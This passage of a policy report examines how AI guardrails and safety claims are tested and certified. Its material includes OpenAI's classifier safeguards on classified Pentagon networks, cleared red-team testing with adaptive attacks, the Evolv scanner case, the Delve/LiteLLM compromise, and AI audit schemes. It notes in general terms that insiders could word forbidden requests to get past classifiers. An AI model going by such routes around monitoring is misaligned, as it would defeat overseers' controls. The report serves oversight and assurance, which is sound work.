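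A safety case can also look complete but be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case, and QinetiQ had reviewed it as independent adviser. The official inquiry found the case full of errors, largely because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. A ministry could make the same assumption about a guardrail that many other agencies use.

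### Why ministries seldom hire outside assessors

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) examines why outside assessment is still uncommon. Imperial College London supported the study, and most of the researchers work at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national AI institute. The researchers reviewed government guidance and conducted 15 interviews with officials and companies between August and October 2025. This evidence is enough to identify obstacles but not to show how common each one is. The companies also stand to gain if ministries buy more assurance.

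Practice varies widely. The intelligence agencies do most of their assurance in-house and, according to one interviewee, generally do it well. Interviewees said the armed forces had "pockets of excellence" in testing but little experience with AI. The police sent their facial recognition software to the National Physical Laboratory, which brought in a private company.

Because no certification scheme exists for assurance companies, they can't prove that their work is good and government buyers can't tell good companies from bad ones, so buyers rely on their own staff. The companies also struggle to get access to the data and real uses they would have to test against. High-level guidance such as JSP 936 doesn't specify what to measure, and short contracts give companies little reason to invest in working it out.

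Buyers also face slow procurement and scarce test facilities, and some officials assume that anything the government has bought must already have been assured. Classified work narrows the choice to companies and people with clearances. Some officials distrust both vendors and the outsiders who might check them. One interviewee thought that assurance done wholly "outside of Crown control" would not be trustworthy, while others saw vendors' safety claims as companies assessing themselves.

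Karner and colleagues recommend certifying assurance providers, which the British government already plans to do, and suggest that national standards and accreditation bodies help set the standards. They also want precise benchmarks, multi-year contracts, a central office that tells agencies what assurance they need, and trials of outside assessors on low-risk systems.

Benchmarks should come before the certification of assessors. Certifying an assessor doesn't show whether a guardrail works, and even an excellent assessor can't pass or fail a product until someone has decided what miss rate is acceptable. One interviewee wanted the government to set the thresholds, companies to test against them, and the government to validate the result with its own staff or a third party. This seems the most promising arrangement in the study for guardrails, because the ministry decides how much risk is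 acceptable while someone else can do the measuring.

### OpenAI's safeguards in a classified deployment

*Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 28 February 2026) describes OpenAI's contract to run AI models on the Pentagon's classified networks. "Department of War" is the Pentagon's new secondary name. OpenAI set three limits: no mass surveillance of Americans, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. It said the contract had "more guardrails than any previous agreement" for classified AI. These guardrails are OpenAI's own, not a separate product, and are partly meant to constrain the Pentagon itself.

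| OpenAI's claim | What the public can see | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The models run only in the cloud, always with safeguards | OpenAI's statement | OpenAI and the Pentagon |
| Classifiers help show whether anyone crosses the limits | OpenAI's statement, without error rates | OpenAI, and the Pentagon if it runs its own tests |
| OpenAI staff with clearances are "in the loop" | No numbers, and no account of their powers | OpenAI and the Pentagon |
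| The contract protects the limits | Several excerpts | Anyone for the excerpts, the two parties for the rest |

OpenAI says that this design lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the limits. OpenAI is independent of the Pentagon, so this is a real check on what the Pentagon does, and a stronger one than a written usage policy. But OpenAI also built the classifiers and decides how to run them, so its verification is only a first-party claim that they work. The account mentions no outside assessor.

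Outsiders can do some checking with the published excerpts, which show that the contract prohibits less than OpenAI's limits do. OpenAI's limit rules out directing autonomous weapons at all. The contract says that the system won't "independently direct" them where law or department policy requires human control. That sentence would not forbid the system from doing so where neither required it. OpenAI argues that its safeguards and the cloud-only design close the gap, since fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. It also says that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they change later. The excerpt on weapons gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, which supports this claim, but the general reference to "Department policy" is undated.

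Two days later OpenAI added wording that forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data the government has bought. A classifier may have trouble enforcing this. If an analyst asks for a summary of 5,000 location records, the text of the request may not show whether the people are American, how the government got the data, or what the analyst intends. OpenAI's staff could ask about these things if they see the request and have the authority to do so.

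The public doesn't know what the classifiers look for, how often they miss it, or whether they block a request or only report it. It also hasn't seen the full contract, the logs or any record of incidents. The Pentagon knows more, but OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over the safeguards and updates them itself, so any tests the Pentagon runs can go out of date. A British officer who bought the same service under JSP 936 would need notice of every update in order to repeat the tests.

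### The case for secrecy and its costs

Much of this secrecy is justified. Analysts' prompts reveal what an intelligence agency is looking for. A published list of blocked topics would show a foreign service which subjects are sensitive and help an insider word a forbidden request so that it got through. Test prompts also stay useful for longer if they are secret. OpenAI's classifiers would probably work less well if the company published their exact settings.

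When test results are classified, outsiders can't tell a good safeguard from a poor one. Only the vendor and the ministry can, and the vendor wants to keep the contract while the ministry wants to keep the tool. A failure would embarrass both, and classification can hide an embarrassing result as easily as one that is dangerous to disclose. Other agencies and allies may then buy the same product without learning what went wrong the first time.

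But outsiders don't need most of the facts that need protecting. They can judge a test reasonably well without seeing the prompts if they know who ran it, which version they tested, how many attacks they used and what the result was.

### Cleared testers and a public summary

A workable compromise would give independent testers security clearances and let them publish a short summary. It could go like this:

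1. Before the test, the ministry writes down the miss rate and false-positive rate it will accept, and what the summary will contain.
2. A body outside the programme, such as the national auditor, chooses testers who have no financial tie to the vendor.
3. The testers work inside the secure network on the exact version and settings that the ministry will use. They write attacks that the vendor never sees, and they also test adaptively.
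4. The accountable official, the auditor and a committee of the legislature receive the full report. The vendor receives enough detail to fix the faults.
5. The testers publish the summary once the vendor has had a fixed time to make repairs.

A hypothetical summary might report that version 4.2 of a product missed 12 of 600 new attacks, which puts the true miss rate for attacks of that kind between about 1% and 3.5%. It might also report that the product wrongly blocked 40 of 3,000 ordinary requests, that two testers needed four days to find a reusable way past it, and that the vendor has since replaced the classifier. It would leave out the prompts, the rules and the name of the military system. If the exact rates were too sensitive to release, the testers could state only whether the product met the limits, provided the limits were public.

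The pieces of such an arrangement already exist. QinetiQ, a private company, runs tests at 16 Ministry of Defence sites under a long-term agreement, according to Karner and colleagues. The National Physical Laboratory published its results on police facial recognition. The UK AI Security Institute tests unreleased models and publishes some of its findings. In the US, Section 1533 would let the Pentagon reuse another agency's assessment. A proposal in the House Armed Services Committee for fiscal 2027 would create a central register of test facilities, including academic and commercial ones, that the armed forces could use.

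Independence would be the hardest part to secure. A company that depends on a ministry for its clearances and most of its income has good reason not to upset it. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod, had clearances and expertise but still approved a bad safety case. It would help if the auditor chose and paid the testers, and if their contracts ran for several years whatever the results. Few people probably have both clearances and the skills to attack language models, so ministries would have to start with the systems that could do the most harm.

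The public would still have to trust the testers, because it could not repeat a classified test. A ministry could also try to classify a bad result after seeing it, so it has to agree in advance what the summary will contain. The auditor should also be free to announce that a test took place and that the ministry has withheld the outcome.

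## False assurance claims and the accreditation of AI auditors

Most people who rely on a published test result see only a score and the name of the organisation that ran the test, and they assume that the organisation reached its own conclusions. In two American disputes, one over weapons scanners and one over security certificates, critics said this assumption was wrong. Neither dispute concerns a dedicated guardrail product, though the software involved in the second is close to one.

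### Evolv's score of 2.84 out of 3

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners called Express. More than 800 schools in 40 states had them by late 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of what people are carrying, and software flags anything that looks like a weapon. Their main attraction is that visitors don't have to empty their pockets. The customer picks a sensitivity setting, as with a guardrail, and a higher setting catches more weapons but raises more false alarms over laptops and water bottles.

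In 2021 Evolv's chief executive said the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives" (BBC News, *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*). In March 2022 the company gained apparent outside support. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) at the University of Southern Mississippi published a report on a field test at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, which gave Evolv's Express scanner 2.84 out of 3. Evolv called this "third party validation" from "a trusted, fully independent third party".

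NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* says the public report was 25 pages long and the private version 52. The university released the longer one by mistake in response to a records request. The private report gave Express 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives, and BBC News reported that the scanner had missed them in 42% of 24 walkthroughs. The scanner also missed two very small handguns.

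Ten misses in 24 is a small sample, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 63%. Published accounts also differ slightly on the overall detection rate for knives, which NBC Chicago puts at 58% and the research firm that obtained the report puts at 53%. But even a 22% miss rate would be inconsistent with a claim to detect all weapons.

A product can miss that many knives and still score 2.84 because the score is an average. Nine perfect marks of 3 and one of 1.3 average 2.83. *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, by the research firm IPVM, says the criteria gave far more weight to features such as working LED lights and a connection icon than to finding weapons. An overall score could hide a guardrail's failures in the same way, so buyers should ask for the score in each category.

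### How the report was written

IPVM based its account on more than 1,000 pages of documents. According to those documents, NCS4 sent Evolv a template for the scoring criteria, and Evolv filled it in and revised it until the day before the test. After the test, the report went through at least 14 drafts. In one, an Evolv employee used tracked changes to delete the 1.3 score and a statement that the system was "incapable of detecting every knife". A draft contract names Evolv as the sponsor at a fixed price, which two unnamed people put at roughly $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two lunches, listed at $10,000 each, and the NCS4 director in charge of the test took part in the sponsorship discussions.

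Both organisations dispute this account. NCS4 said Evolv had used tracked changes only to give feedback, that NCS4 kept control of the original, and that the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. Evolv said it had never asked to change a score, but IPVM cites an email from the day before publication in which Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a score, which NCS4 left in.

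Evolv also argued that publishing the scanner's weaknesses would give attackers a blueprint, and that security professionals could read the private report under a confidentiality agreement. That is a reasonable argument for not naming the knives that got through, which the BBC didn't name either, but a poor one for leaving out that any did, especially when the evaluators had recommended "full transparency to potential customers".

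Evolv had advertised NCS4's report as validation, but NCS4 told IPVM that its reports of this kind "are not research output or a validation of capabilities", because the exercises lack the necessary controls.

Evolv had a similar problem in Britain. In a February 2024 press release, it listed the UK government's National Protective Security Authority among testers that had found Express highly effective. The BBC found that the authority doesn't do this type of testing, according to Silicon UK, and Evolv changed the wording after talking to the authority.

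### The FTC's complaint and settlement

On 26 November 2024 the FTC filed a complaint against Evolv and a settlement that the company had already signed. All five commissioners voted in favour. The complaint alleged, among other things, that Express had failed to detect weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that someone used to stab a student in October 2022. The school then raised the sensitivity, and the complaint put the resulting false alarm rate at 50%.

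The other part concerned the claim of independent testing. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the FTC alleged that Evolv had failed to disclose that it helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences. A seller can therefore face legal action over how it describes a test, whether or not the product works.

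No court ruled on these allegations, although NBC Chicago's headline says that the FTC "finds" that Evolv made false claims. On 5 December a magistrate judge approved the settlement, in which Evolv neither admits nor denies the allegations. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company said that it disagreed with the FTC and that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of the technology. That is partly fair, because the complaint doesn't say that Express is useless, but it does say that the scanners missed weapons and improved on metal detectors by less than schools had been told.

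The order in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) lets Evolv make claims about detection, false alarms or test results only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. This means tests that qualified people carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The same rule would be harder to apply to a guardrail vendor, because guardrail testing has no settled method yet. A vendor could point to a fixed list of public attack prompts and say, with some justification, that everyone tests this way.

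The penalty was light. Evolv paid nothing, but had to let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The offer excluded schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying or had bought 15 or more. Evolv estimated that it covered 237 of its 5,323 scanners, or about 4%. Ferguson says the FTC did not get more because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the law the FTC was using allows only orders about future conduct, not refunds. He thought even the right to cancel was at the limit of the FTC's powers, and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, dissented from that part.

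Evolv is now more careful to say who tested what. Its website lists evaluations by the Transportation Security Administration, a Homeland Security laboratory and the non-profit National Safe Skies Alliance, and puts a test it commissioned under a separate heading. The public still can't read the results. Authorised organisations can request two of the reports from the testers, and customers can see the commissioned one under a confidentiality agreement.

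### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells software for obtaining security certificates and audit reports, such as SOC 2 reports on its customers' security controls. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* gives its valuation as $300 million.

On 19 March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver published an investigation based on a leaked spreadsheet. Infinity Compliance, a publication about the compliance industry, says the spreadsheet allegedly contained hundreds of draft reports that may never have had a proper independent audit. Delve was also accused of producing identical reports for different customers, fabricating evidence of security controls, and passing certification work to unaccredited firms overseas.

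Delve denies this. It says the reports resemble each other because the industry uses standard templates. It also says it isn't an auditor and that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final documents. "We have never signed an audit report," the company said. Accorp, an audit firm drawn into the controversy, publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the blog Development Corporate. Analytics Drift reported that no regulator had begun formal action as of 4 April.

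The leaked drafts alone can't settle whether the auditors checked the claims they signed. Half-finished reports in standard wording are to be expected whether Delve prepared templates for an honest auditor or the auditor signed whatever Delve sent. The auditors' working papers would show whether they asked for evidence, tested any of it and ever rejected a claim. Customers don't normally see these papers, so the companies that bought the certificates were no better able to judge than the public.

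### The compromised LiteLLM packages

LiteLLM, one of Delve's customers, was compromised five days after the allegations appeared. Sacra's *LiteLLM compromise pushes gateway adoption* dates the compromise to 24 March 2026. LiteLLM is an AI gateway, a program that lets developers reach many companies' models through one interface. Toolradar records that its maker also advertises "guardrails across every model", so an agency could use it to run the checks this report is about.

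Malware got into LiteLLM through a dependency, other software it relied on, according to ThreatCluster's *Techcrunch LiteLLM Malware Incident Exposes Compliance Issues with Delve*. The malware stole login credentials and used them to reach further systems. The researcher Callum McMahon discovered it after it shut down his computer. Developers were downloading LiteLLM up to 3.4 million times a day.

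The news site TechCrunch reported LiteLLM's connection with Delve on 26 March. Coverage listed in Toolradar's *LiteLLM in the Media* shows that LiteLLM had obtained two security certifications through Delve. On 30 March TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM was leaving Delve. AllMind AI's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve* adds that LiteLLM's chief technology officer planned to recertify through Vanta, a Delve competitor, and to hire an independent auditor to check the controls. Delve had offered its customers free re-tests. No one seems to have alleged that Delve caused the malware or that the auditors could have spotted it.

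For a government that uses a gateway, the stolen credentials are the most worrying part. Only the guardrail should have the models' access keys, but if it is part of the gateway, this arrangement puts all the keys in one program, where malware can steal them. The recruitment company Mercor said that a cyberattack on it was linked to the LiteLLM compromise.

In November CISA added a flaw in LiteLLM to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to a report listed by Toolradar. The flaw appears unrelated to the March malware.

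### Why a valid certificate would not have covered the package

Even if LiteLLM's auditor had been conscientious and everything DeepDelver wrote were false, a SOC 2 report would describe how well the company's controls had worked over a past period of several months. To test those controls, the auditor might pick 25 code changes and check that a second engineer had approved each one. The auditor might also check that former employees had lost their access and that somebody had reviewed the security alerts.

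None of this involves inspecting the package that a developer downloads on 24 March. If the malware came in through a dependency, LiteLLM's engineers could have followed every procedure the auditor examined and still have shipped it, and the certificate would still have been accurate. Good procedures probably make such failures rarer, so a certificate is some evidence about the vendor, but it describes the vendor's security practice rather than the integrity of the artefact.

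Checking the package itself takes different evidence, and the check that works depends on how the malware got in. If an attacker adds code to a finished package, an outsider who rebuilds it from the published source will get a different hash and detect the change. If the malicious code is in a dependency, the outsider's copy will contain it too and the hashes will match. The better defence is then a fixed list of approved versions of every dependency, with a delay before accepting new ones. A ministry that carries updates into an isolated network by hand already has such a delay, which would have protected it in this case.

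### False security claims and the False Claims Act

Companies that sell to the US government face a stronger law than the one the FTC used against Evolv. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The falsehood also has to be material, meaning it could affect the decision to pay. Employees who report the fraud can bring the case themselves and normally receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers.

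The settlement closest to a guardrail dispute is with Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with vulnerable software while claiming that the software met recognised security standards. The Justice Department contended that the claims were false whether or not anybody had broken into a machine. A former employee brought the case and received $1.9 million. As with Evolv, the settlement isn't a finding of liability.

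On that reasoning, a guardrail vendor could be liable for a false statement about its testing even if no attack ever got through. The law also covers anyone who causes another company to submit a false claim, so it could apply to a certifier that knowingly issued worthless certificates to federal contractors. A vendor that honestly relied on such a certificate would probably not be liable, because it didn't know the certificate was worthless, but the agency would still have a bad product.

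The law works best against precise statements. If a vendor tells the Pentagon that a named laboratory tested version 4.2, when the laboratory actually tested version 3.9, the lie is easy to prove. "Verified integrity" could mean so many things that it would be hard to prove false, and a vendor's lawyer might prefer the phrase for that reason. The law also depends on someone inside the company coming forward, and by then the product may have been in use for years. Agencies can make a vendor's claims specific enough to disprove by writing the version, the settings and the measured error rates into the contract.

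### Who pays and what the assessor sees

Several schemes try to prevent bad assurance instead of punishing it. They differ most in what they let the assessor see.

| Scheme | Who pays | Access for the assessor | What is public | Could it cover a guardrail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO accreditation | The assessor pays the accreditor, and the vendor usually pays the assessor | Whatever the test method requires | Which assessments the assessor is competent to do | Yes, once there is an agreed test method |
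| AIUC-1 | The company that wants the certificate | Policies and records, plus the running agent | The standard and the fact of certification | Only as part of a certified agent |
| AI Assurance Levels | Not fixed, but most likely the audited company | From limited internal information to continuous deep access | The level and a summary, if auditors follow the proposal | Not designed for it, but adaptable |
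| SB 813 (2025 text) | Most likely the companies seeking certification | Set by each private certifier's approved plan | Depends on the plan | Possibly, as an AI application |
| AB 1405 (2025 text) | Auditors pay to enrol, and clients pay for audits | No new right of access | A register of auditors | Only if the audit falls under the law |

### Accreditation under ISO standards

Accreditation is the oldest of these. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the US, examines an assessor against an international standard. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 to organisations that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 to organisations that certify how a company is managed. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for those that certify how a company manages AI.

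Accreditation would have prevented the problem with Evolv's report to some extent. An accredited laboratory has to identify and address threats to its impartiality, use methods it has shown to be valid, and keep records that the accreditor can inspect. It would find it hard to explain at its next inspection why a client had written the scoring criteria and proposed deletions. But the laboratory could still have accepted Evolv's money and let Evolv decide whether to publish the report.

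Accreditation also has a scope, which lists the tests a laboratory is competent to perform. A laboratory accredited to test cryptographic modules can truthfully call itself accredited while running a prompt-injection test that no accreditor has examined. Buyers should therefore check whether the scope includes the test they are relying on. Few scopes seem to cover guardrail tests yet, because an accreditor needs an agreed method to check the laboratory against.

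Accreditors use proficiency testing, in which several laboratories examine the same sample and the accreditor compares their results, and this method would suit guardrails well. An organiser could give ten laboratories a guardrail with 20 planted weaknesses. If a laboratory found only three, its next clean report would be weak evidence that a guardrail was sound. The exercise would test a laboratory's skill at adaptive attacks, which an inspection of its paperwork could not show, and it could use a dummy product so that no vendor had to reveal secrets.

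None of this would have applied to the SOC 2 reports in the Delve dispute, because SOC 2 reports come from licensed accounting firms, not ISO-accredited certifiers. Those firms follow their own profession's rules and review one another's work.

### AIUC-1 and the insurer's incentive

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025 and also arranges insurance against agents' mistakes. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor checks the applicant's policies and records, and testers attack the running agent. The certificate lasts a year, with new technical tests at least every quarter.

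AIUC-1 is much better evidence of a system's behaviour than a SOC 2 report because it involves repeated test attacks. Quarterly tests won't keep pace with a product that changes every week, but they are more frequent than FedRAMP's annual assessments.

Its link with insurance is the most interesting part, because an insurer has to pay when a certified product fails and so has a reason to find the faults first. An ordinary certifier loses little apart from some reputation. The strength of the insurer's reason depends on who carries the risk. If the company that sets the standard earns fees on each policy while another insurer pays the claims, it has much the same incentive as any other certifier to certify more customers. Insurance suits losses that an insurer can price, such as a refund that a chatbot wrongly promised. Nobody has a good way to price the exposure of an intelligence source,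 and a government usually bears such losses itself.

AIUC-1 certifies agents, so a guardrail vendor can't simply apply for the certificate. But the standard's requirements include filtering harmful inputs and testing an agent's resistance to attack, so a good guardrail would help a customer's agent pass. The vendor might then truthfully advertise that its product is "used in AIUC-1 certified agents". Buyers would learn almost nothing from this about the guardrail's miss rate, since the agent might have passed because it had access to very little.

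### Levels of assurance for AI audits

In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, published a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most advanced models. The proposal addresses the question of access and sets out four AI Assurance Levels. The institute doesn't plan to perform the audits itself.

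At level 1, auditors have limited time and limited internal information, which is roughly how outsiders test new models today. Higher levels give them deeper access for longer. At level 4, auditing is continuous and must work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Rival governments might want this standard before relying on each other's promises.

The levels describe how much the auditor could have missed, not how good the product is. Evolv's publicity left this information out. A reader who saw "2.84 out of 3, with criteria and edits by the manufacturer" would have trusted the score less, even without knowing about the knives. SecureIQLab's count of blocked inputs for F5 AI Guardrails would presumably rank near the bottom of such a scale, which is fine if the buyer knows it.

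The proposal covers companies' overall safety and security practices, so it would need adapting for a guardrail. At a low level, auditors might send the guardrail prompts from outside. The next level could also give them the exact version, the settings and the vendor's failed tests, and a higher one could add the classifier's weights and a list of its training data. The top level would be expensive and hardly worth it for an assistant that answers questions about travel rules. A defence ministry could request that level for a system on a classified network, where the ministry would have to find testers with clearances anyway.

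Sellers may quote the auditor's level of access as if it were a grade. An auditor with very deep access can still conclude that a product is bad, so "audited at level 3" is useless without the result.

### California's registry and private certifiers

California has tried to regulate AI auditors directly through AB 1405, an auditor-registry law that dates from September 2026. The text that legislators debated in 2025 requires auditors to enrol with a state agency before performing the audits the law covers. It also requires the agency to publish enrolled auditors' details, let the public report misconduct by them, and keep those reports.

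A registry is much weaker than accreditation, because enrolling shows only that an auditor filled in a form and paid a fee, not that it can find a flaw in a guardrail. Still, a public file of complaints would be useful in a dispute like Delve's, where outsiders couldn't tell which firms had done the audits or what other clients thought of them. The registry wouldn't cover a company that only prepares documents for the auditor, which is how Delve describes itself. Auditors may also advertise themselves as "registered with the State of California", and buyers may mistake this for approval.

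SB 813 is more ambitious. In Senator Jerry McNerney's spring 2025 version, the attorney general would approve private organisations that certify AI models and applications. Each organisation would submit a plan for judging risks and checking that companies followed its rules. A certified developer would get some protection in court if its AI injured somebody.

Supporters argue that private specialists can update their rules faster than a legislature can, which is true for guardrails. Critics worry about letting developers choose their certifier. If one organisation demands adaptive testing and another accepts a questionnaire, and both certificates give the same legal protection, most companies will pick the questionnaire. The attorney general could withdraw approval from the lax certifier, but would need staff who can tell a hard test from an easy one. Proficiency tests would help here too.

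Since that version covered applications as well as models, a guardrail might have qualified. But the reward was protection from lawsuits over injuries, which is worth little to a vendor whose customer is a ministry and whose likely failure is a leaked document. It would respond much more to procurement rules than to liability law. A ministry could copy the useful part of the idea by approving several assessors, assigning one to each product instead of letting the vendor choose, and paying the assessor directly.
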